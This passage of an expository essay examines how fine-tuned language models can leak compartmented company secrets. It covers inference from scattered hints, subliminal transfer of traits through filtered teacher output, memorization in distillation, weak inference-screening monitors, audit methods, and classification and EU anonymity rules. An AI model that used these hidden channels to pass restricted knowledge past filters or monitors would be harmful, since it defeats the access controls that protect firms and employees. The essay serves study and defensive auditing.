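which is a probability of about 29%. He then notices that the firm has paused its own low-temperature valve project. If he considers that five times as likely under a takeover, his estimate rises to 67%. A request for the names of engineers who know Harlow's software, four times as likely under a takeover, takes it to 89%. (The multiplication exaggerates if the three events share some other cause, such as a supply contract.) He still doesn't know the price.

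A model with only the engineering adapter attached could make the same inference, and it would still satisfy non-interference. Emptying the acquisition files while leaving the engineering files alone would not change its answer. Let $s$ be the secret, $E$ the engineering files and $O$ everything the model returns to Chen. If we ignore public text, the secret can affect $O$ only through $E$, so

$$I(s; O) \le I(s; E)$$

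where $I$ is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. In words: the model can't tell Chen more about the secret than the engineering files imply. But they may imply a lot.

### Hints scattered across training data

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a developer could keep a dangerous fact from a model by deleting every statement of it from the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". They used only well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded place and added noise to the distances. No training document named the place, but afterwards the model could often say, without writing out any reasoning, that City 50337 was Paris, or what people eat there.

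Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked worse than training on them, and for the cities it essentially failed. Supporters of training want a model that notices patterns spread over thousands of reports, and here a model used that ability to recover a fact that the data's owner had tried to leave out. The comparison is old, though, and the researchers didn't let the models reason in writing about the examples in the prompt, as current models routinely do. They also found that trained models recovered such facts unreliably, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

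In a later experiment, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025, *Out-of-Context Abduction*) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots but on none of their conversations. When given typical replies from one of these chatbots, the model could infer the chatbot's name. This is closer to Chen's case because the model had to find the best explanation for an observation.

Neither experiment measures how often a model would guess a real company's plans. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, comes nearer, with 128 questions about each of 16 invented firms. Four language models read each firm's entire public record, and two versions of Al Ameen's own analysis program answered the same questions. Nobody had labelled which answers the records supported, and a raw score can mislead, because it mixes three things:

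$$\text{score} = L \cdot R + G$$

Here $L$ is the share of questions that the record answers, $R$ is the share of those that the reader gets right, and $G$ is the share of all questions that the reader gets right by luck. For example, most firms are not about to be bought, so a model that always answers "no" when asked whether a firm is about to be bought scores well even if nothing has leaked. Always giving the most common answer was correct in 479 of 1,842 cases.

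For 56 of the 128 questions, no reader gave a correct answer for any firm. No reader attempted 19 of those, including one about the name of an acquisition target. This is reassuring about public records, but the results depend on the readers. Adding one more reader cut the number of unattempted questions from 31 to 19, and the four language models were not the strongest available. Internal engineering files also contain hints that a firm would never publish, such as the order to Chen's team.

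### The same fact under two labels

Sometimes a reader needs to infer very little to learn a protected fact. An engineering manager planning how to combine the two product lines might write a budget of $4.2 million and note that this is 10% of the purchase price. The budget is an engineering document that the engineers need, but anyone who reads it can calculate the $42 million price that the acquisition files protect.

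Separate adapters can't help here, because the engineering adapter learns the price from the budget. Exact unlearning of all 50 acquisition files also fails, because the model was still trained on the budget.

DOMBA's cautious averaging also fails if the budget and the acquisition files are in different halves of the data, because both of its models are then trained on data that reveals the price. The basic procedure in *DOMBA* assigns compartments to the halves at random. If $k$ compartments contain the same secret, the chance that they are all assigned to the same half is $2^{1-k}$, which is 50% for two compartments and about 6% for five. The firm could group them deliberately, but someone would first have to notice that a budget of 4.2 million reveals a price of 42 million, and a search for the price would not find the budget.

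Under the same executive order, anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information in a new document must carry over its markings. The rule works if the writer knows where the information came from, but an engineer who receives the 10% figure in a meeting may not know that it came from a restricted file.

### Training data from a restricted model

Suppose the firm wants more examples for Chen's model, so it asks Ben's model, which was trained on the acquisition files, to write 5,000 questions and answers about valves. An engineer deletes every answer that mentions Harlow and saves the rest as engineering documents. Chen is allowed to read all of them, so the all-documents rule from Bhatt's group would allow the firm to train his model on them, even though the acquisition files helped shape the model that wrote them.

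Alex Cloud, lead author of *Gradient Routing*, showed with another group in 2025 that this kind of training can pass on more than the text contains. They instructed a *teacher* model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a *student* model on them, and the student began to name owls as its favourite animal. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that human readers and models used as judges find at most a slight trace of the bias in such data.

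Number frequencies alone can carry part of the effect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the numbers from a biased teacher model with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, training on these draws still passed on 40–92% of the preference. A preference can also pass through faithful paraphrases. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that training on a biased model's paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by about 18 percentage points, even when the text contradicted that preference.

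A teacher model can pass on skills as well as preferences to a student model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 44%, or to 60% when they restricted both models' adapters to the attention layers. In another test, they taught the teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of the other prompts.

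The hardest test is the most relevant to restricted knowledge. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn an arbitrary mathematical function. The student then trained on the teacher's word lists and ordinary answers, none of which contained digits. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real examples. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities. A student that trained on the teacher's written text learned to reply with four whole numbers, but not which numbers to give.

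### When the two models are related

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

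A student model can pick up its teacher's preference even if the two don't share an origin. Tang and colleagues trained tens of thousands of small students and counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. When teacher and student started from identical models, 97% of runs passed this test, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. When they started from Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data or both, 16–47% passed, with typical increases of 0.8 to 6 points.

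The firm's setup carries the most risk, because it probably tunes Ana's, Ben's and Chen's models from the same public model. It could reduce the risk by writing training data with a model from a different family, but it would be safer to use a model that has never been given the restricted files.

### Do documents pass too?

Evidence that traits pass from one model to another doesn't establish that documents do. A teacher model's preference for owls shifts its probabilities slightly in thousands of places, whereas a single fact such as the price of Harlow may affect very few of its answers about valves.

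In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model with 12 billion weights on a million web texts, then trained a student with 1.4 billion weights to match the teacher's probabilities on the same texts. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that an ordinary model of the student's size had not. The student memorized 18 of them, or 0.9%. Training on text the teacher had written transferred 2.7 times as many such passages as training on its probabilities. A teacher can recite a memorized passage in its output, and the student then trains on it. This test can't settle Chen's case, because the student also trained on the original texts.

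*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) shows that a memorized fact can pass from one model to another through answers to other questions. A small teacher network memorized random labels for a set of points, with three possible labels. A student network learned from 60% of the points, along with the teacher's probabilities for them, and then had to label the rest. It got about 50% right, while a student that saw only the labels themselves got about 30%, no better than guessing. In some other set-ups, the student recovered every withheld label. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the result depends heavily on how much the teacher's probabilities are smoothed.

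Firms also use *synthetic data*, meaning invented records that a tuned model writes in the style of real ones. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on film reviews or news stories and gave an attacker only the model's synthetic texts. The attacker could tell whether a record had been in the training data with an AUC of 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news. A planted phrase had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model itself.

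Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, built a stronger attack, partly inspired by subliminal learning. They fine-tuned a Gemma model with 12 billion weights on the Enron emails, with planted passages repeated ten times each, and had it write 100,000 new emails. They then trained a second model on the new emails, so that faint traces could add up in its weights. The second model let them detect planted passages and complete the endings of some. Releasing only the new emails was still much safer than releasing the first model.

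The simplest precaution is again to restrict everything Ben's model writes to people who may read all of its training documents, but then Chen could not use the 5,000 valve questions. Differential privacy is less restrictive. If the firm tunes the teacher with a privacy limit of ε per record, the same limit covers anything the teacher writes and any student trained on that output, provided nobody uses the original records again. But the limit applies to each record separately, so it gives little protection to a secret that appears in many records.

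### Paraphrases and policies

Bhatt and colleagues include internal policies and strategic plans among the things a tuned model can leak. These leaks are often harder to detect than a leaked salary. Suppose 30 of the firm's personnel files each describe an engineer who threatened to leave and got a raise of about 15%, but no file states this as a rule. A model trained on those files might, when helping Chen write to his manager, suggest that he mention another job offer and ask for 15%. A tester who compared this advice with each file would find no copied text.

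Membership inference can miss knowledge that a model learned from paraphrases. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on paraphrased documents and ran nine membership inference attacks using the originals. The attacks became much weaker, although the model kept the underlying knowledge. A firm that trains a model on staff summaries of restricted memos could therefore test for the memos and find no sign of them, even though the model has learned their contents.

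Restricted information can also affect the subject of a text without appearing in it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared in the stories, but it influenced their setting and imagery enough that a second model, shown two stories, could match the word to the right one up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Short pieces such as jokes did not reveal the secret. The secret was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly knowledge in a model's weights would influence what it writes.

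Separate adapters do protect against this kind of leak, as long as Chen's adapter hasn't trained on text derived from the restricted files.

### Clever readers

Bell and LaPadula's access control rules govern who may open a document. They were never meant to stop a reader like Chen from drawing conclusions from what he is allowed to read. If a model infers the acquisition from engineering files, a defender of these rules could say that the access controls worked and that someone was careless to send that order to Chen's team.

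I think this is right about the controls but understates the model's effect on them. In a larger firm with 10,000 engineering memos, Chen would need about 21 working weeks to read them all at five minutes each. He would never do that on a hunch, and his job might require only 50 of them. The firm could leave the rest open because hardly anyone would combine the information in them. A model that has trained on all 10,000, or can search them all in an afternoon, removes that protection.

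Researchers have seen a similar change outside companies. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) argues that language models make it easy to link scattered anonymous posts to real people, and that this may force people to reassess what counts as private online. The posts were already public, but connecting them used to take skilled work.

Easy inference therefore changes which files should share a compartment, but the mechanism that separates compartments still works. The firm could treat the weights of a broadly trained model as a compilation and give them a stricter label than any single file has. Bell and LaPadula's rules only require a label that covers the inputs, so the stricter label would be a matter of judgement. The firm could also split the engineering files into smaller compartments, but it would lose some of the synthesis that made training attractive. If it took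 either measure too far, it would repeat the overreach that Pozen criticised by restricting harmless files because they might be part of some mosaic.

Asking another model to block risky inferences is less promising. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that models responded safely to every harmful request stated outright in a short prompt. When the models had to piece the same requests together from scattered fragments, they responded safely only 52–60% of the time. The paper tested requests for dangerous help rather than company secrets, but a model that screens Chen's answers would face a similar task.

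Changing the revealing document may work better. Al Ameen planted facts in the invented firms' records, then replaced the sentences that gave them away with vaguer but still truthful ones. This hid from all four language models every fact that rested on a single statement, and it took 40% less editing than deletion. In Chen's case, management could have ordered his team to document the interfaces for every outside valve maker. That would have meant more work for the engineers, and a model could still have found the paused project and the search for people who know Harlow's software.

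## How an access boundary can be tested, and what proof institutions demand

Rewording a revealing memo or splitting a compartment changes which records Chen may draw on. Once the firm has decided which records those are, it still has to convince an auditor, a security officer or a regulator that the model uses only those records to answer Chen. The firm can point to how it built the system, or it can test the finished system by asking it questions and examining the answers. These two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, and institutions differ in which they accept.

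### Proof from the design

If no acquisition file influenced any weight used to answer Chen, no question can extract an acquisition file from those answers. Jayaraman and colleagues give a proof along these lines for their adapter schemes, Activate, Merge and Union. They call a response *relevant* to a user's domains if the system generated it with the weights trained on those domains, plus any weights that belong to no domain. Access control is correct if every response to every user is relevant. All three schemes meet this definition because the system attaches only adapters trained on domains the user may read.

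The proof is short because it assumes that the system identifies users correctly and that users cannot change the list of domains attached to their queries. The definition also lets every response use the shared base weights, so the proof doesn't cover secrets already in those weights.

An auditor would want records as well as an argument. For Chen, the firm could keep a list of every file used to train the engineering adapter, each file's label at the time of training, and evidence that the training machine couldn't reach any other files. It could then store a hash of the finished weights (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes) and log the hash of the weights the server loaded when Chen asked a question. The base model, the router and the search program's embedding model need the same records. An auditor could also rerun the training and compare hashes, but an exact match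 takes special settings because graphics processors often add numbers in a different order each time.

None of this rules out a fault in the code. When Copilot picked up emails that a policy excluded, the policy was right but the program didn't follow it. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore measure their systems as well as proving them correct. Evaluators of secure computers have long wanted both. The Common Criteria, an international standard for judging security products, has seven levels of assurance, from "functionally tested" at the bottom to "formally verified design and tested" at the top.

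### The audit game

Jayaraman and colleagues describe their test as a game between an auditor and the system. The auditor may log in with any permissions, but otherwise only asks questions and reads the responses. In the example firm, one round could go like this:

1. The auditor logs in to a test account with access to the acquisition files only, and asks a question based on them, such as what the firm is offering for Harlow.
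2. The system checks the account's permissions and answers.
3. The auditor logs in to a second account, with access to the engineering files only, and asks the same question.
4. The system checks these permissions and answers again.
5. The auditor scores both answers and compares them. If the first is better by at least a chosen amount, the system passes.

The auditor has to compare test accounts instead of Ben's and Chen's real accounts because the two sets of permissions must not overlap, and all three employees are allowed to read the engineering files.

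The amount by which the first answer beats the second, averaged over many questions and pairs of accounts, is the *access advantage*. Let $f$ be the model, $S_u$ the first account's domains and $S_v$ the second's. Let $\mathrm{relv}$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how much an answer reflects the data in $S_u$ when the system runs under the permissions shown. The system achieves an access advantage of $\alpha$ if

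$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,S_v}\big[\mathrm{relv}(f(q), S_u) \ominus \mathrm{relv}(f(q), S_v)\big] \ge \alpha$$

where the questions $q$ come from $S_u$ and $\ominus$ is some measure of difference, such as subtraction. If the score is the share of correct answers, this is the utility gap described earlier. Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 in accuracy sufficient to infer that access control is working.

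Their other version, the *Domain Distinguishability Index* (DDI), uses membership inference. In the experiments the auditor doesn't send one question to two accounts. The auditor switches on the adapters for one set of domains, $S_i$, and runs an attack that tries to tell $S_i$'s training records from those of an unrelated set, $S_j$. If $O^{(S_i,S_j)}$ is the attack's output and $m$ a measure of its success, such as the AUC, then

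$$\mathrm{DDI}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{S_i,\,S_j}\big[m\big(O^{(S_i,S_j)}\big)\big]$$

A privacy researcher would want this attack to fail. Here success is good news, because it suggests that the adapter in use learned from its own domain and not from the other one. The table gives the AUC version for Llama-3.1-8B with one domain switched on:

| Attack | WMDP | GPQA | SimpleQA | RCV1 | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
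| Loss | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Zlib | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Reference | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The loss attack is the simplest and only checks how well the model predicts each record. The zlib attack adjusts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The reference attack compares the tuned model's predictions with those of the same model before tuning.

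PubMedQA stands out because its ten domains are artificial clusters of similar articles, so an adapter trained on one also gets better at predicting the others. The loss attack can't easily distinguish this general improvement from memorisation of particular articles. When 1% of outside records are wrongly flagged as training records, the loss attack correctly identifies 16% of the training records and the reference attack 98%. Both attacks were run on the same adapters, so the 0.81 reflects a weak attack rather than a weak boundary. Jayaraman and colleagues warn that the index is only as good as the best available attack.

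Combining adapters can lower the score too. With two domains switched on under Merge, the loss attack's AUC on PubMedQA dropped to 0.66, even though the merged adapter contained nothing from the other domains. A low DDI is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself show a leak.

### Why a high score can hide a leak

The game can detect large failures. When the same researchers replaced adapters with short tags in the prompt, the index fell almost to the level of guessing. But the game is much worse at detecting small leaks, which may be the failures that matter under need-to-know.

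Suppose one of the 50 acquisition files ends up in the training data for the engineering adapter. The auditor switches on that adapter and tests whether engineering records look different from acquisition records. The attack separates the engineering records perfectly from the other 49 files and can only guess about the leaked one, so the AUC is

$$\frac{49}{50} \times 1 + \frac{1}{50} \times 0.5 = 0.99$$

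That would count as an excellent result, and the leaked file could be the one with the price in it.

The accuracy version can also miss a leak. If the acquisition account answers 45 of 50 questions correctly and the engineering account answers five, the advantage is 0.8, four times the suggested threshold, even though one of the engineering account's five correct answers might be "42 million dollars".

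These problems arise because the game and non-interference compare different things. In the notation used earlier, where $M_D(a, x)$ is the output for question $x$ under policy $a$ from a model trained on data $D$, the audit game asks whether

$$M_D(a, x) \quad \text{and} \quad M_D(b, x)$$

differ for two users with different policies $a$ and $b$. Non-interference requires

$$M_D(a, x) \quad \text{and} \quad M_{D'}(a, x)$$

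to be identical for one user when only the forbidden data changes. Jayaraman and colleagues draw a similar contrast. They point out that earlier work on indistinguishability tries to remove the visible effects of different data, whereas their systems try to make the domains as distinguishable as possible. Two adapters can be very different and still both contain the secret.

### Training with and without a compartment

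A stronger test follows directly from the definition of non-interference:

1. The auditor has the firm train the whole system normally, and then again without the acquisition files. The base model, the other files and the random seeds stay the same.
2. The auditor logs in to both systems with Chen's real permissions.
3. The auditor sends both systems the same questions and records the answers, the token probabilities, any refusals and the response times.
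4. The auditor looks for differences.

If the firm claims strict separation, a single difference in what Chen receives disproves the claim. The auditor should first train the system twice on identical data to see how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the acquisition files. If every component that serves Chen has the same hash in both systems, the auditor has little need to ask many questions, although faults in the running server could still cause leaks.

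The firm has to rebuild every part of the system that the acquisition files could have influenced, including the router, the search index and any grouping of domains. A test that retrained only the adapters would miss the leak in AdapterSwap's retriever, which learns from samples of every group, including restricted ones. Rebuilding these parts costs little if the firm uses adapters. For a model with removable modules, the test requires a second pretraining run, which few organisations would pay for. They could test a small version of the model instead, but they would have to assume that the large one behaves the same way.

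An auditor who removes the whole compartment from the training data can detect any influence it has on the model, even from the number of files. Changing the price from 42 million to 43 million throughout the acquisition files shows whether that one figure influences the model. Neither test detects a leak from a design memo that contains the price but is labeled as engineering, because the memo is the same in both training sets. To detect that leak, the auditor would have to know everywhere the price appears, including the budget that reveals it through a percentage, and change it in each place.

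Some designs, such as differential privacy, DOMBA and GRAM with mixing, deliberately let restricted records have a small effect, so the auditor will find differences and has to measure them. One way is to write 20 canaries, toss a coin for each, and plant only those whose coin lands heads in the acquisition files. After training, the auditor uses Chen's account to guess which ones were planted. The chance of guessing all 20 correctly by luck is about one in a million. In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed that a single training run with many such coin tosses can be enough to audit a claim of differential privacy.

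The same design can check a stated ε. If each canary counts as one record and we ignore δ, nobody can expect to guess correctly more often than

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

of the time, which is about 73% for an ε of 1. An auditor who does reliably better has found an error in the claim or in the code. An auditor who does no better than chance has learned less, since someone with a better attack might succeed. Likewise, if an attack recovers none of 300 independent canaries, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would recover fewer than about 1% of similar ones. That confidence doesn't extend to other attacks, or to a real secret that appears in the files more often than the canaries did.

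### Classifying and approving a model for secret work

When a model is trained on classified records, officials must decide what classification the model itself gets. In the American system, specially designated officials make original classification decisions, and other staff apply those decisions using written guides. The DoD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is the manual for this work and took effect in January 2025. A guide for a particular programme could include an entry for model weights.

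There seems to be no public American rule for classifying a model trained on classified records, though a classified rule may exist. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI* states that models trained on sensitive data inherit the data's classification. This is the cautious assumption and agrees with Bell and LaPadula's rules, but it is a company's statement, not a government decision.

In May 2025, the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies published joint guidance on AI data security. It advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. If "input data" includes the training data, every answer needs the labels of every compartment whose data trained the model. To give an answer a lower label, an authorized person would have to decide that it contains nothing restricted. Extraction tests could inform that decision but couldn't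 replace it.

Under federal practice, a system needs separate permission to run. Assessors check its security controls, and a senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Many of those controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One control requires the system to enforce approved rules on where information may flow. Another, optional control calls for searching for covert channels, such as differences in response time, and estimating how much information they could carry. That would cover the delay Chen might notice on a busy day for the Harlow deal. NIST's assessment guide lists three methods: examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the mechanism. The Pentagon's own supplement, the *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, has tables of security priorities for the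 people who build a model and the infrastructure it runs on.

Under this process, an official can approve a system that falls short of non-interference, because the official accepts a risk instead of certifying that there is none. That is reasonable for most software, but for a model that mixes compartments it puts a heavy burden on the official, who has to use tests that can't find every leak to judge how likely one is.

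All these checks also depend on correct labels, because a record with the wrong label would pass both the audit game and the with-and-without test. The Pentagon has started to automate part of the labeling. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo from Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg that orders a small trial within six months. If it succeeds, an Air Force system called ACME is to become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. The Air Force had complained that the manual process has high error rates and often over-classifies information, so software might well improve the labels. But Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence he was concerned about information being misclassified and shared unintentionally.

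### When EU law counts a model as anonymous

The test in European data protection law concerns people rather than clearances. If a model is anonymous, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to running it, so companies have a strong reason to claim anonymity. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out how to judge such claims.

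Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both "insignificant". This must hold for every person concerned, taking account of all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

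The EDPB says that a model designed to provide personal data from its training can't be anonymous. Ana's model therefore fails the anonymity test if the firm builds it to answer questions about named employees, even though Ana is allowed to read the files. A model trained under the all-documents rule from Bhatt's group can fully satisfy need-to-know and still be full of personal data. The anonymity test also doesn't protect the price of Harlow, because that isn't personal data.

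For other models, the opinion calls for more evidence than most leak tests provide. An average score isn't enough, because the risk must be insignificant for each individual. Regulators should consider what someone with direct access to the model could do, which is a problem for filters and credential checks that leave the data in the weights. They may demand less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, but they should still consider what would happen if the model leaked. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

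The company has to supply the evidence. Regulators should look for records of how it chose and filtered its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, who tested the model and what they found. They should also compare the amount of training data with the number of weights. For fine-tuning, that comparison may not help the company. If the firm's 100 personnel files contain 50 kilobytes of text each, they total 5 megabytes, and Tan's group estimated that an adapter of a common size could hold 10 megabytes. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, it may conclude that the company has broken its duty to show compliance.

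A model that fails the test can still be lawful, but the firm must treat it as personal data, have a legal basis for using it, and respect people's rights over their data. Safeguards that fall short of anonymity can still help the firm justify the processing. Treating the model as personal data is probably the realistic course for Ana's adapter.

The EDPB has since drafted broader rules, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and opened them for comment from July to 30 October 2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), an assessment depends on whether someone can single out a record, link it to other information, or infer something from it. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the inference criterion covers generative models that people can query to extract individual training data. The criterion also covers facts deduced by arithmetic,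 such as one engineer's salary worked out from two published totals, which a test for copied text would miss.

The draft doesn't require zero risk. But Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) points out that a contractual ban on identifying people carries less weight than a legal one, so a clause in Chen's employment contract would help the firm only a little. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that the draft also allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. This could help when a firm gives a model to an outside company that can't identify anyone, but it is less likely to help between Ana and Chen, who work for the same employer.

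Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that EU member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October that would make more personal data available for AI training. Even if that position became law, it wouldn't determine who inside a company may receive what a model learned.

### Matching the evidence to the standard

The same piece of evidence can satisfy one institution and be nearly useless to another:

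| Standard | Evidence that could meet it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Records of what every component trained on, confirmed by identical results with and without the restricted files | A high audit-game score |
| A lower classification than the training data | A decision by an authorised official, supported by proof that restricted records never reached the weights | Failed attempts to extract secrets |
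| Federal approval to operate | Documents, interviews and tests, with an official's acceptance of the remaining risk | A proof of the design without a test of the running system |
| Anonymity under EU law | Records showing that personal data was left out, or private training with a strict limit, plus documented attacks on the weights and the answers | Output filters, access lists or users' promises |

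Separate adapters suit the first two rows because the firm can identify files that were never used to train a given set of weights. Differential privacy fits the last row better because "insignificant" allows a small risk, but the limit must cover everything the model learned about a person, not just one record. Approximate unlearning and credential checks provide no comparable proof, so the firm can only list attacks that failed.

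Such a list also goes out of date. The EDPB tells regulators to take account of technological developments, and a model that resisted every known attack in 2024 may not resist those of 2026. The firm would have to keep testing for as long as anyone has a copy of the weights. A reliable record that the engineering adapter trained on ten particular files will still be good evidence after new attacks are invented.
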